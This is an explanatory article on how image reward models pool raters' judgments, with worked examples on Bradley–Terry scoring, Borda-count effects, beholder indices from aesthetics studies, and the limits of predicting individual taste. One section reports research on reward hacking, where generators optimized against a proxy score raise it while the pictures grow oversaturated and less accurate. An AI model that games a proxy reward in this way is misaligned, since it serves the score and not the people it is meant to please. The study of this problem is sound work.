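# Individual taste in image reward models: predicting a person or a spread of ratings instead of an average

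## What image reward models score, and for whom

A text-to-image model generates a picture from a written prompt. An image reward model takes a picture, usually with its prompt, and returns a number meant to indicate how much people would like it. Developers use that number to compare generators, to pick one picture from a batch, and to train a generator to make higher-scoring pictures. They fit nearly all widely used reward models to ratings pooled from many people. Since people differ in what they like, some researchers have begun instead to predict the rating one particular person would give, or the spread of ratings across a group.

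### Steering a generator with a score

Most of the generators discussed here are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove some of it at each of several dozen steps, guided by the prompt, until a picture is left. A reward can be used to adjust the model's weights, to choose among finished pictures, or to change the prompt.

Developers can use a reward model to fine-tune an image generator, which means changing its weights. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, generated pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.4 in 50 steps, scored them, calculated how a small change in each trainable weight would move the score, and adjusted the weights to raise it. Running this calculation back through only the last step or so worked better than running it through all 50. Reinforcement learning can also raise the score, using only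 the reward model's outputs. The developer samples several pictures for a prompt, scores them, and trains the generator to make the higher-scoring ones more likely. This requires many more scored pictures but works with any scorer. *Krea 2 Technical Report* (Lee, Millon and colleagues) describes reinforcement learning as the last main training stage of a commercial image model. That stage uses separate rewards for aesthetics, prompt-following, legible text and freedom from artifacts, and the aesthetic reward has the most influence.

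In best-of-n selection, the user generates n pictures from different random noise and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the image generator's weights. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) picked the best of 64 this way, then introduced a fine-tuning method because making 64 pictures to keep one takes a lot of computation.

Prompt search changes only the wording of the prompt. *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which a language model writes 20 variations of a prompt, the generator renders each, and the reward model scores the results. The best prompt goes back to the language model as context for another round, up to five rounds in all.

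### Where the scores come from

These models draw on two lines of research. The older is photo aesthetics assessment, which took off in the 2010s with datasets such as AVA (2012), which has about 255,000 photographs with some 200 ratings each. The usual task is to predict the mean opinion score, according to *VILA Learning Image Aesthetics From User Comments With Vision Language Pretraining* (2023), though datasets that track individual raters have existed since at least 2017. The newer line is preference models for image generators, which date from about 2022 and mostly use choices between pictures made from the same prompt. The two lines have overlapped. According to *Human Preference Score v2* (2023), an aesthetic predictor trained on ratings from AVA and from Simulacra, a collection of rated AI images, helped to clean Stable Diffusion's training data. Developers still use both kinds of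 score. *Cosmos 3* (2026) reports results from a preference model that takes the prompt as input and from an aesthetic predictor that rates the image from 1 to 10 without it.

The simplest way to fit a reward model is to absolute ratings. LAION, a non-profit that publishes open image datasets, asked how much people like an image on a scale from 1 to 10. Its first predictor was a linear model fitted to 5,000 image-rating pairs. The input was not the picture itself but its embedding, a list of numbers computed by CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. A common loss for this kind of data is squared error. If s(x) is the model's score for image x and r is a rating, training adjusts the model to make

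$$(s(x) - r)^2$$

small on average. Suppose two people rate the same picture 8 and 4. A score of 6 costs 4 + 4 = 8, a score of 7 costs 1 + 9 = 10, and no score does better than 6, the mean. So a model that sees only the picture ends up aiming at the group mean even if nobody ever computed an average. The loss itself does not force this. Maerten and colleagues also train with squared error, but they give their model information about the rater, and the best answer then becomes that rater's expected score.

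Pairwise choices avoid one nuisance of rating scales, which is that one person's 7 can be another person's 5. The rater sees two pictures and picks one. To turn picks into scores, developers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives the probability that a rater picks image A over image B as

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A} + e^{s_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}.$$

In a Bradley–Terry model, if A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the probability that a rater picks A is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice: 0.31 if the rater picked A, 1.31 if the rater picked B. Training moves the two scores apart or closer together to lower the total loss over all pairs. Adding 10 to both scores doesn't change the probability, so a score of 1.5 has no meaning alone. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) conclude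 more generally in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that pairwise data can identify only differences between scores.

The formula was built to model noisy choices, but when choices from many people are pooled, the noise can also reflect disagreement between them. A fitted probability of 0.73 could describe a hundred people who each pick A 73 times out of 100, or 73 people who always pick A and 27 who always pick B. If the dataset doesn't record who made each choice, both cases produce the same counts and the same scores.

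Xu and colleagues had annotators rank four to nine pictures per prompt. Each ranking yields many pairwise comparisons (a full ranking of nine pictures yields 36), and 8,878 prompts produced 136,892 of them. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) later replaced each single score with a bell curve whose width represents uncertainty.

### Three things a model could predict

Take five people who rate two pictures from 1 to 5.

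| | Ana | Ben | Chen | Dina | Emil | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neon portrait | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Harbour at dawn | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A model trained on the group mean has the same target, 3, for both pictures. That is a fair summary of the harbour's ratings, but for the portrait it matches only Chen's rating and is two points off each of the other four.

When a model is trained on the spread of ratings, its target for the portrait is 40% ones, 20% threes and 40% fives, while its target for the harbour is 100% threes. The model can therefore distinguish a picture that divides the group from one that leaves everyone lukewarm, and its users can still calculate the mean. But the spread doesn't record who gave which rating, so the target would stay the same if Ana and Emil swapped their ratings of the portrait.

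A model trained to predict each person's rating has a target of 5 for Ana and 1 for Emil. Its input has to include something about the person, such as an identifier, a profile, or a few pictures that the person has already rated. The five personal ratings determine the spread, and the spread determines the mean, but neither the ratings nor the spread can be recovered from the mean. Predicting personal ratings takes more data, because a developer can learn something about the group's average from five ratings of the portrait but rather little about Ana.

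Generic assessment predicts an image's mean rating, while personalized image aesthetics assessment (PIAA) predicts one person's rating. For generated images, a personal reward model gives a separate score for each user, and a distributional reward model outputs a probability for each possible score.

### When the score rises and the pictures get worse

A developer optimizes a reward model's score, called the proxy reward, as a stand-in for human judgment, called the gold reward. Overoptimization means raising the proxy reward until the gold reward levels off or falls. Much work on image generation calls largely the same problem reward hacking.

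Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in language models. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the humans. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, they trained smaller proxies on those labels, and they optimized against the proxies while watching the gold score. The gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-n selection the curve was

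$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where R is the gain in gold reward and α and β are constants that depend on, among other things, the proxy's size and training data. The distance d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of outputs has moved from the original model's. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and is gone at d = α/β. Picking the best of 64 corresponds to d of about 1.8. Reinforcement learning followed a related curve, with log d in place of the second d. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it at n = 60,000, which makes it a real prediction. Larger proxies and more training comparisons both raised the gold scores reached. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) keeps the same design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons.

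Ordinary noise explains part of this. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise of the same variance, and both are normally distributed, then only half of any gain in the proxy is a gain in the gold reward, and the rest is noise. Noise of this kind slows progress but never reverses it, so Gao and colleagues infer from the falling curve that the noise must not fit these assumptions or that something else is also going wrong. One obvious candidate is that hard optimization produces outputs unlike anything in the proxy's training data, where its errors can be large and all in one direction.

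With images, the familiar symptom is the "AI look", which *the rise of opinionated models* (2025) describes as shiny and bright, with waxy skin and too much background blur. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* announcement names oversaturated textures as a known issue in text-to-image generation. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced something close to this look by training a generator on HPSv2, the preference model of Wu and colleagues. The HPSv2 score and a separate aesthetic score went up, while measures of whether the picture contained the right objects in the right places went down, and the pictures turned vivid and oversaturated. They also tested HPSv2 on 202 pairs of pictures, each with one clean picture and one with visible defects such as distorted objects. It scored the clean one higher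 in 108 pairs, barely better than chance, so a generator trained on it is penalised very little for a mangled hand if the colours are right.

Those are mostly automatic scores, but overoptimization is a claim about human judgment. Maerten and colleagues tested this with people for prompt search. In blind comparisons, participants ranked pictures optimized for HPSv3 below pictures from the original prompts, at 959 against 1,016 on the Elo scale used in chess. Pictures optimized for Q-Align, another pooled model, ranked lower still, at 922.

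Not all of the AI look comes from this. Lee and colleagues found high saturation and odd textures in checkpoints of their model from before any reward optimization, and they argue that filtering training data by aesthetic score adds its own biases. A pooled score can therefore shape a generator through its training data before anyone fine-tunes on the score. The optimization method also matters. On FLUX.1, another generator, *Are we really tilting?* (2026) compares best-of-n with reward guidance, which pushes the picture toward a higher score during denoising. The reward was another model's answer to whether a sign was readable. Guidance exploited flaws in the reward, while best-of-n improved the reward substantially.

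### Measuring how well a model predicts

Researchers report three measures of accuracy. Pearson correlation is 1 when the model's scores plotted against the human ratings form a rising straight line, and 0 when the two have no linear relation. Spearman correlation is the same calculation on ranks, so it measures only how well the model's ordering of the pictures matches the human ordering. Pairwise accuracy is the share of picture pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the picture the person rated higher or chose. Random guessing gets 50%.

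All three measures depend on whose ratings are used. Suppose Ana rates three pictures 5, 3 and 1, and Ben rates them 2, 3 and 4. Their averages are 3.5, 3 and 2.5. A model that ranks the pictures in that order has a Spearman correlation of 1 with the averages and a pairwise accuracy of 100%. Computed per user, the same model's correlation is 1 for Ana and −1 for Ben, which averages to 0, and its accuracy averages to 50%. Per-user correlations are also unaffected by how harsh a rater is, since subtracting a point from all of Ben's ratings doesn't change his correlation.

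Accuracy also depends on how hard the pairs are. In Wu and colleagues' data, annotators agreed with each other 65.2% of the time when comparing pictures from two versions of Stable Diffusion, and 93.1% of the time when comparing the newer version with GLIDE, a much weaker generator. Xu and colleagues' model reached 65.1% on its own test set, close to the 65.3% of pairs on which their annotators agreed with one another. Pairwise accuracies for models tested on different datasets are therefore hard to compare.

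Maerten and colleagues compared existing reward models' scores with both average and individual ratings of the same collection of generated pictures. HPSv3 had a Spearman correlation of 0.51 with average ratings and 0.40 with individual users' ratings. ImageReward, the model of Xu and colleagues, had a higher correlation with individual ratings (0.28) than with averages (0.23), so models do not always do worse on individual ratings. When they do, differences in taste are only one possible cause. Careless ratings also lower the correlation with individual users' ratings, and averaging several people's ratings cancels out these errors along with differences in taste.

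## Measuring how much of the disagreement is taste

When Ana gives the neon portrait a 5 and Emil gives it a 1, their tastes may differ, one of them may have clicked carelessly, or Emil may give everything low scores. A single round of ratings can't separate these explanations, so researchers who study taste have every rater score the same images twice.

### Four parts of a rating

Let r be the score that rater j gives image i in session t. A simple model splits it up as

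$$r_{ijt} = \mu + a_i + b_j + c_{ij} + e_{ijt}.$$

Here μ is the average of all ratings. The term a is shared taste, or how far raters in general place the image above or below that average. The term b is how generous the rater is across all images. The term c is private taste, or how much more or less this rater likes this image than a and b would predict, and it stays the same in both sessions. The term e is whatever changes from one session to the next, such as slips, moods and second thoughts.

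A single session gives only the sum of c and e, so we can't separate them. A second session helps because only c repeats.

The size of each part is its variance, called a variance component. Psychologists usually call the image the stimulus and the rater the judge, so the components are σ²(S) for shared taste, σ²(J) for generosity, σ²(J×S) for private taste and σ²(E) for error. Two raters' scores for the same images rise and fall together only because of shared taste, so their average covariance is σ²(S). One rater's scores from two sessions also have private taste in common, so their covariance is σ²(S) + σ²(J×S). The variance of one rater's scores within a session also includes error, so it is σ²(S) + σ²(J×S) + σ²(E). Subtraction then gives σ²(J×S) and σ²(E), and the spread of the raters' averages gives σ²(J).

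In 2006 the psychologist Hönekopp combined the components into two "beholder indices" for a study of facial attractiveness:

$$bi_1 = \frac{\sigma^2_{J\times S}}{\sigma^2_{J\times S} + \sigma^2_S}, \qquad bi_2 = \frac{\sigma^2_{J\times S} + \sigma^2_J}{\sigma^2_{J\times S} + \sigma^2_J + \sigma^2_S}.$$

Both indices give the private share of the variance that remains after removing noise. The first excludes a rater's general tendency to score generously, as a habit of using the scale, while the second includes it as taste. *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* cautiously counts only the interaction, σ²(J×S), as personal.

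### Abstract paintings and faces

In *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016) applied the method to art. They showed 95 women aged 19 to 33, most of them psychology students in Vienna, 100 little-known abstract paintings and 100 photographs of men's faces. Each woman first viewed the whole set quickly to get a sense of the range, then rated every image from 1 to 7, and did the same again a week later. The table gives the results for the women, about half of the group, who rated by their own taste.

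| | Abstract artworks | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulus (shared taste) | 0.460 | 1.179 |
| Judge × stimulus (private taste) | 1.342 | 0.677 |
| Judge (generosity) | 0.380 | 0.260 |
| Error | 0.653 | 0.480 |
| First beholder index | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| Second beholder index | 0.79 | 0.44 |

For the paintings, the first index is 1.342 / (1.342 + 0.460) = 0.74, so about three quarters of the stable differences in liking were private. For the faces, it is 0.677 / (0.677 + 1.179) = 0.36. Error made up 23% of the total variance for the paintings and 18% for the faces, so it cannot explain most of the disagreement about the paintings. The model's three components for shifts between sessions together made up less than 2% of the variance in both cases.

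"Stable" here means stable for a week. If a woman's opinion of a painting really changed during that week, the change counted as error. Remembering her old score and repeating it raised the estimate of private taste.

### The best score a model could get

The same components give an upper limit on how well any model can predict one person's ratings. Take a single rater in a single session. Her generosity doesn't affect the correlation, and the variance of her scores across images is σ²(S) + σ²(J×S) + σ²(E). A perfect model of the mean outputs a, the shared part. Its covariance with her scores is σ²(S), and dividing by the two standard deviations gives

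$$\rho_{\text{mean}} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_S}{\sigma^2_S + \sigma^2_{J\times S} + \sigma^2_E}}.$$

A perfect personal model outputs a + c, so its ceiling is

$$\rho_{\text{personal}} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_S + \sigma^2_{J\times S}}{\sigma^2_S + \sigma^2_{J\times S} + \sigma^2_E}}.$$

For the paintings, the first formula gives a correlation of √(0.460 / 2.455) = 0.43 and the second gives √(1.802 / 2.455) = 0.86. For the faces, they give 0.71 and 0.89. If scores and ratings are normally distributed, a correlation ρ corresponds to a pairwise accuracy of ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π.

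| Ceiling for one person's ratings | Abstract artworks | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect model of the mean: correlation | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| Perfect personal model: correlation | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Perfect model of the mean: pairwise accuracy | 64% | 75% |
| Perfect personal model: pairwise accuracy | 83% | 85% |

A model that predicted the average rating perfectly would still get more than a third of one woman's preferences between paintings wrong. Personalization could improve predictions much less for faces.

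These ceilings are easy to check because the expression under each square root is a correlation. The first is the expected correlation between two raters, which is 0.19 for art and 0.50 for faces. Leder and colleagues report 0.19 to 0.21 and 0.48 to 0.58. The second is the expected correlation between a rater's two sessions, which is 0.73 for art and 0.79 for faces, and they report averages of 0.71 and 0.80. Some of the difference arises because the reported figures also cover the women who did not rate by their own taste. All these numbers come from the same ratings, so the match confirms little beyond the arithmetic. For other datasets, a quick estimate of the ceiling is the square root of the average correlation between raters for a model of the mean, or the square root of the retest correlation for a personal model.

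A perfect personal model would predict a woman's ratings of the paintings better than her own ratings from the week before (0.86 against 0.73), because her earlier ratings are noisy too and the model's output isn't. Testing against the average of her two sessions would halve the error variance, which would raise the personal ceiling from 0.86 to 0.92 but the ceiling for the mean only from 0.43 to 0.46.

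These are all typical values. The mean can predict a person with conventional taste better than 0.43, and a person with eccentric taste much worse.

### A reliable average is not agreement

Many studies of ratings report Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that psychologists designed to measure the reliability of a test with many questions. When researchers use it on ratings, each rater takes the place of a question. If the average correlation between two raters is r and there are k raters, alpha is approximately

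$$\alpha = \frac{k r}{1 + (k-1) r}.$$

Alpha approaches 1 as the number of raters grows, as long as the average correlation between raters is positive. Kramer, Mileva and Ritchie (2018), in *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, point out that 80 raters whose scores correlate at only 0.10 produce an alpha of 0.90. They also asked ten students how much each of 200 strangers and celebrities looked like the student's own mother or father. The students had different parents, so they had no reason to agree. Their ratings of the strangers had an average correlation of 0.08, but alpha was still 0.48.

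In the Vienna study, alpha was 0.92 for the paintings, even though private taste was nearly three times as large as shared taste. Alpha measures how closely the group's average would match the average of a similar group. An average over about 200 people, as in the AVA photo dataset, would have an alpha of 0.98 even if any two people's ratings correlated at 0.19. A developer can therefore train a model on very reliable averages that match almost no individual's taste.

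Photographs show the same gap. Brielmann and Pelli (2019), in *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure*, had 757 people online each rate the beauty of 225 everyday photographs from a set of 900. When they split the raters randomly into two halves, the halves' average ratings correlated at 0.976, while the ratings of two individuals correlated at 0.40 on average.

Brielmann and Pelli put shared taste at 19% of the variance, personal taste at 58% and noise at 23%. These figures are not comparable with the Vienna ones because Brielmann and Pelli squared the correlations between raters before reading them as shares of variance. In the model above, the correlation between two raters is already a share of variance. Squaring it would cut the shared part of the stable variance for the Vienna paintings from 26% to about 7%. Without squaring, the photographs come out at roughly 40% shared, 48% private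 and 12% noise, which gives a first beholder index a little above one half. This conversion is rough because the retest figure comes from a follow-up with 59 other people who rated 45 photographs twice in one sitting. Kramer and colleagues ran both calculations on their own ratings of the attractiveness of unfamiliar faces and got 37% shared taste from squared correlations, against 69% from the beholder index.

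### What moves the estimate

Both indices depend heavily on the range of images, because shared variance is large when some images are obviously better than others, so neither index is fixed for faces or for art. Leder and colleagues ran pilot ratings to make sure their set included both liked and disliked paintings. If they had added enough awful paintings to double the stimulus component, and nobody's taste had changed, the first index would have dropped from 0.74 to 0.59 and the ceiling for a model of the mean would have risen from 0.43 to 0.56.

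Studies of faces give some evidence of this. Kramer and colleagues got an index of 0.31 for attractiveness, while Hönekopp had found 0.49. They suggest that theirs was lower because their faces covered a wider range of ages, and students tend to agree that older faces are less attractive. *Determinants of Shared and Idiosyncratic Contributions to Judgments of Faces* (Albohn, Martinez and Todorov, 2024) tested the idea directly and found that more diverse faces increase the shared variance.

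The amount of private taste in ratings also depends on what raters are asked. The other half of the Vienna women had to rate each image as people in general would. For faces, the shared component rose from 1.179 to 1.432 and the index fell to 0.27, as one might expect. For paintings, the index also fell, to 0.68, but the shared component hardly moved (0.460 to 0.453). The women put less of their own stable taste into the painting ratings, but their error went up and their guesses about general taste did not converge. Telling annotators to judge general appeal may therefore suppress their private taste without producing a consensus to replace it.

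Specker, Forster and colleagues (2020), in *Warm, lively, rough?*, asked 100 students to rate three abstract artworks on 14 scales, twice. The first beholder index was 0.34 for warm–cold and 0.86 for liking, so people who agreed on what a picture was like still disagreed about whether they liked it. The half who were studying art history agreed with one another no more consistently than the psychology students did. Three similar artworks are very few for estimating a stimulus component. When Specker and colleagues repeated the study with 50 new people, the index for liking was 0.85, but happy–sad dropped from 0.41 to 0.21. They recommend using the index only to tell whether a judgment falls above or below 0.5. Leder and colleagues give no confidence intervals either, so the second decimal place in their results deserves little weight.

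Even the answer format can affect the result. In a working paper on the face experiments, *Determinants of Shared and Idiosyncratic Contributions to Judgments of Faces* (2023), yes-or-no answers produced more shared variance than scales with several points.

The estimate also depends on who the raters are. The Vienna group was young, female and mostly from one university department, and a broader group might well disagree more. Albohn and colleagues found that, of the observer traits they examined, age best predicted idiosyncratic variance. If older and younger people like different faces, the model counts the difference as private taste, even though everyone of the same age may share it. So a large private component doesn't prove that each person needs a separate model, because some of it could be taste shared within groups. Sex made little difference in Brielmann and Pelli's data, where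 men's and women's average ratings correlated at 0.94. The main exception was pictures of nude couples, which women rated as more beautiful.

Removing raters who contradict themselves lowers the error component and raises both ceilings, but the ceilings then apply only to people who rate consistently.

### Landscapes, buildings and twins

*Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts* (Vessel, Maurer and colleagues, 2018) compared ratings of five kinds of image. *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* (Bruder, Frieler and Larrouy-Maestri, 2024) recalculated the agreement from the open data by correlating each person's ratings with the average of everyone else's. The correlations were 0.85 for faces, 0.60 for landscapes, 0.40 for interiors, 0.38 for the outsides of buildings and 0.31 for artworks. They are close to a direct measurement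 of the ceiling for a model that predicts the average rating. The figure for faces is higher than both the 0.71 and 0.43 from Vienna, and the figure for artworks is lower than both. Noise doesn't explain the ranking, because Vessel and colleagues found that people were about equally consistent with themselves in every domain.

Their explanation is that faces and landscapes matter in similar ways to most people's daily decisions, whereas buildings and paintings do not. According to the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics' *Beautiful nature* (2018), faces also ranked highest, followed by landscapes, when people had to press keys rapidly to keep a picture on the screen. This supports the ranking but doesn't test the explanation.

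The ranking doesn't extend to all pictures of people. In Brielmann and Pelli's photographs, shared taste was highest for scenes (33% on their squared measure) and lower for people (21%). Most of their pictures of people showed someone doing something, and only 41 of the 346 were faces.

*Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared* (Bignardi, Smit and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed ratings from two samples of Australian twins, of 1,547 and 1,231 people. In the larger sample, differences between individuals accounted for 69% of the variance for abstract images, 44% for faces and 35% for scenes. Abstract images were again the most personal by a wide margin, though scenes were less personal than faces in this sample. For comparison, adding the judge and interaction components in the Vienna data gives about 60% for paintings and 36% for faces.

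Twins also allow an estimate of genetic influence, because identical twins share nearly all their genes and fraternal twins share about half on average. Averaged over the three kinds of image, ratings correlated at 0.64 between identical twins, 0.60 between fraternal twins and 0.54 between unrelated pairs. Genes therefore have only a small effect on which pictures a person prefers. They have a larger effect on typicality, which is how closely a person's taste follows the group average. Genetic differences accounted for 36% of the variation in typicality for scenes and 33% for faces. For abstract images, Bignardi and colleagues found no genetic effect on typicality, and the environment that twins share accounted for 29% of the variation. Two people can be equally atypical and still like different pictures, so the heritability of typicality doesn't show that people inherit preferences for particular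 pictures.

The twin data also help with choosing between the two beholder indices. Genetic differences accounted for 26% to 41% of the variation in how high people's ratings were overall. Some of that variation could come from a general tendency to give high or low scores, so Bignardi and colleagues used a task in which the second sample had rated faces on something other than looks, and subtracted that tendency. The genetic share was still 27% for scenes and 29% for faces. Part of the judge component therefore seems to be a real difference in how much people enjoy looking at pictures, which favours a value between the two indices. The choice doesn't matter for a developer who only needs to rank images for one user.

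### From paintings and faces to generated images

The formulas apply to any images that people rate twice, but the numbers transfer less easily. A text-to-image model can produce portraits, landscapes and abstractions, so the share of private taste will depend on what users ask for.

Defects such as mangled hands and failures to follow the prompt probably raise the shared component for generated images, because almost everyone marks them down. Both problems become rarer as generators improve. Agreement then falls, as it did among Wu and colleagues' annotators when neither picture came from a much weaker generator. If the shared component for the Vienna paintings were halved and nothing else changed, the ceiling for a model of the mean would fall from 0.43 to 0.32. A pooled reward model could therefore become less useful to individual users as pictures get better, even if it still predicts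 the average just as well.

The effect of comparing pictures made from the same prompt is less certain. According to *Taxonomy of Individual Variations in Aesthetic Responses to Fractal Patterns*, Vessel and Rubin argued in 2010 that people agree about real-world images because they attach similar meanings to what is shown. Two pictures of the same harbour share most of that meaning, so this source of agreement should shrink. But the comparison also removes private feelings about harbours, which are a source of disagreement, and it isn't obvious which loss is larger.

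The ceilings also change how to read an accuracy figure. In tests by Maerten and colleagues, HPSv3's scores had a correlation of 0.40 with individual users' ratings. That is close to the highest a model of the average rating could reach if those users' ratings correlated with one another only as well as the Vienna women's ratings of abstract art did. If they correlated as well as the women's ratings of faces, such a model could reach about 0.71 without any personalization.

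## What averaging over raters removes

Suppose two groups of equal size rate three pictures from 1 to 10.

| | First group | Second group | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture A | 9 | 2 | 5.5 |
| Picture B | 2 | 9 | 5.5 |
| Picture C | 6 | 6 | 6 |

C has the highest mean, so a reward model fitted to mean ratings steers a generator toward C, which is nobody's favourite. C is a sensible compromise if everyone has to get the same picture, since A or B would leave half the people with a 2. But a generator makes a new picture for each request, and giving each group its favourite would raise the average rating from 6 to 9. A model that has learned only the means can't do this because it scores A and B the same.

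Pooled choices also lose the strength of each rater's preference. Suppose 60% of raters slightly prefer picture D, giving it a 6 and picture E a 5, while the other 40% strongly prefer E, giving it a 9 and D a 2. The mean ratings are 4.4 for D and 6.6 for E. But if each rater picks the picture they rated higher, D wins 60% of the comparisons, and a Bradley–Terry model fitted to those choices scores D higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

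### How pooled choices become scores

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied reward models whose training data leave out something that affects people's choices, such as who the rater is. They proved that a Bradley–Terry model trained on pooled choices ranks items by Borda count, a rule from voting theory. Here, a picture's Borda count is the probability that a random rater would pick it over a random alternative.

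The reason lies in the training loss. Training stops when no small change to any score lowers the loss, and for each picture a that happens when

$$\sum_b P(a \succ b) = \sum_b \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_a - s_b)}}.$$

The left side adds up how often raters pick a over every other picture b, and the right side adds up how often the model predicts they will. The right side grows with the score of a, so a picture that wins more often must have a higher score. The proof assumes unlimited data, comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, and a model that can give each picture any score.

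With only two pictures, the Borda count is a majority vote, but with more, the ranking of two pictures can depend on a third. If we add a picture F, which the 60% group rates 3 and the 40% group rates 5, D beats each of the other two in 60% of comparisons, so its Borda count is 0.6. E beats D 40% of the time and always beats F, so its count is 0.7. E now ranks first, although 60% of raters prefer D to E and nobody prefers F to E. The larger group could reverse this by pretending to like E least, which would cut E's count to 0.4. As Siththaranjan and colleagues point out, raters can therefore gain by misreporting their preferences.

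In image preference data, the alternatives to a picture are the other pictures the developer generated for the same prompt. Adding pictures from a weak generator to the comparisons could therefore change how two pictures from other generators rank against each other.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a generator on people's choices without a separate reward model. In one of its examples, a group values three responses at 6, 1 and 4, and another group of equal size values them at 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest mean. DPO also ranks it above the first when the third response makes up 2% of the alternatives in the data, but ranks the first above it when that share is 4%. More data of the same kind doesn't correct the ranking.

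The ranking also depends on how consistently raters choose. In the example with only D and E, suppose each rater's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with one rating point worth one unit of score. The 60% group, who rate D one point higher, then pick D only 73% of the time, while the others pick E almost every time. D wins 44% of comparisons, so E ranks first, as it does by the mean. With a little inconsistency, the totals partly reflect how strong raters' preferences are, but a developer who sees only the totals can't tell how much.

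Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a picture's Borda count also equals its average percentile within each rater's own ratings. A picture someone adores can't count for more than that person's top percentile, so strong likes and dislikes usually carry less weight than in a mean. The researchers give the example of a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well-off. Most of them would rather not read about grants for low-income students, and their many mild preferences outweigh the strong preferences of the few students who badly need the information. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that giving extra weight to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

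Pairwise choices can favour a compromise that mean ratings would not. Shirali and colleagues describe three equal-sized groups who judge summaries. The first values long summaries at 4, medium ones at 1 and short ones at 0. The second has the reverse preference. The third values medium summaries at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries have the highest mean, at 1.33, but medium ones win 50.3% of comparisons against either, so DPO favours medium summaries even though no group feels strongly about them.

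Pooled choices put pictures in the same order as their means if raters' departures from the mean are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every picture. Ordinary noise might fit that description, but taste fits it less well because some pictures divide people much more than others. No method that uses only anonymous comparisons can recover the order of the means in every case, since the same 60–40 split can come from a minority that cares a lot or one that hardly cares. Some information about raters helps. Shirali and colleagues derive an approximate correction for DPO that requires only a second choice by the same person for each choice.

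### When a split vote becomes a single label

Many developers simplify the data further by keeping only the majority's choice for each pair, so a 3–2 vote looks the same as a 5–0 vote.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied the effect on reward models for text. They obtained the individual annotations behind two datasets of paired chatbot answers: MultiPref, in which four annotators compared each pair, and HelpSteer2, in which three to five annotators rated each answer from 1 to 5. Annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs where all of them saw a tie or only a slight difference. Zhang, Wang and colleagues then examined a sample by hand to find the causes. Length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref disagreements and 44% of those in HelpSteer2, while errors in the answers played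 a part in only 14% and 24%, so most of the disagreement was about what people wanted.

Their reward models mostly missed this. One model, trained on aggregated HelpSteer2 ratings, scored two answers an average of 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed on the better one and 0.86 points apart when most of them saw a tie. The gap was 1.22 points when annotators disagreed and 1.34 when they disagreed strongly. A generator trained on these scores would get nearly as much reward for pleasing one group of annotators as for doing something everyone likes.

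Zhang, Wang and colleagues also tested whether a small gap between two answers' scores could reveal a divisive pair, one that annotators disagree about. Standard reward models got between 0.40 and 0.49 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Training on every annotator's label instead of the majority's didn't help, even though it keeps the split votes in the data. As with average ratings, a single score can't distinguish a divisive pair from an evenly matched one. Models that also predicted how much annotators would vary reached 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2, and predicted individual choices just as accurately as the standard models. Another option is pairwise calibration, in which a set of reward functions splits between two answers in the same proportion as the raters.

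Image datasets can lose disagreement even earlier, when the data is selected. *Position* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2026), which argues that universal aesthetic alignment narrows artistic expression, describes how HPSv3's developers chose their data. Nearly 89% of the annotators were between 18 and 40, and annotators had to match professional artists 80% of the time to qualify. Only pairs with more than 95% confidence between annotators went into training. These filters produce clean labels, but few pairs that divide people by taste pass them. The width of HPSv3's bell curve can't reveal much about differences in taste if its training data contains few of them.

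### Why a high cut-off favours some kinds of picture

Developers often keep only pictures with a high predicted average rating, for use as training data or finished output. Ratings from the Vienna study of abstract paintings and faces show the effect this filter can have. Suppose the scores follow normal distributions and a picture passes if it scores two points above the typical picture of its kind on the seven-point scale.

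| Share of pictures that pass | Abstract paintings | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| By one woman's stable taste | 7% | 7% |
| By the group's average | 0.2% | 3% |

Each woman had about as many favourites among the paintings as among the faces. But the women had different favourites among the paintings, so the paintings' average scores clustered in the middle and almost none reached the cut-off. A filter on average scores can remove nearly all pictures of one kind even when everyone likes some of them.

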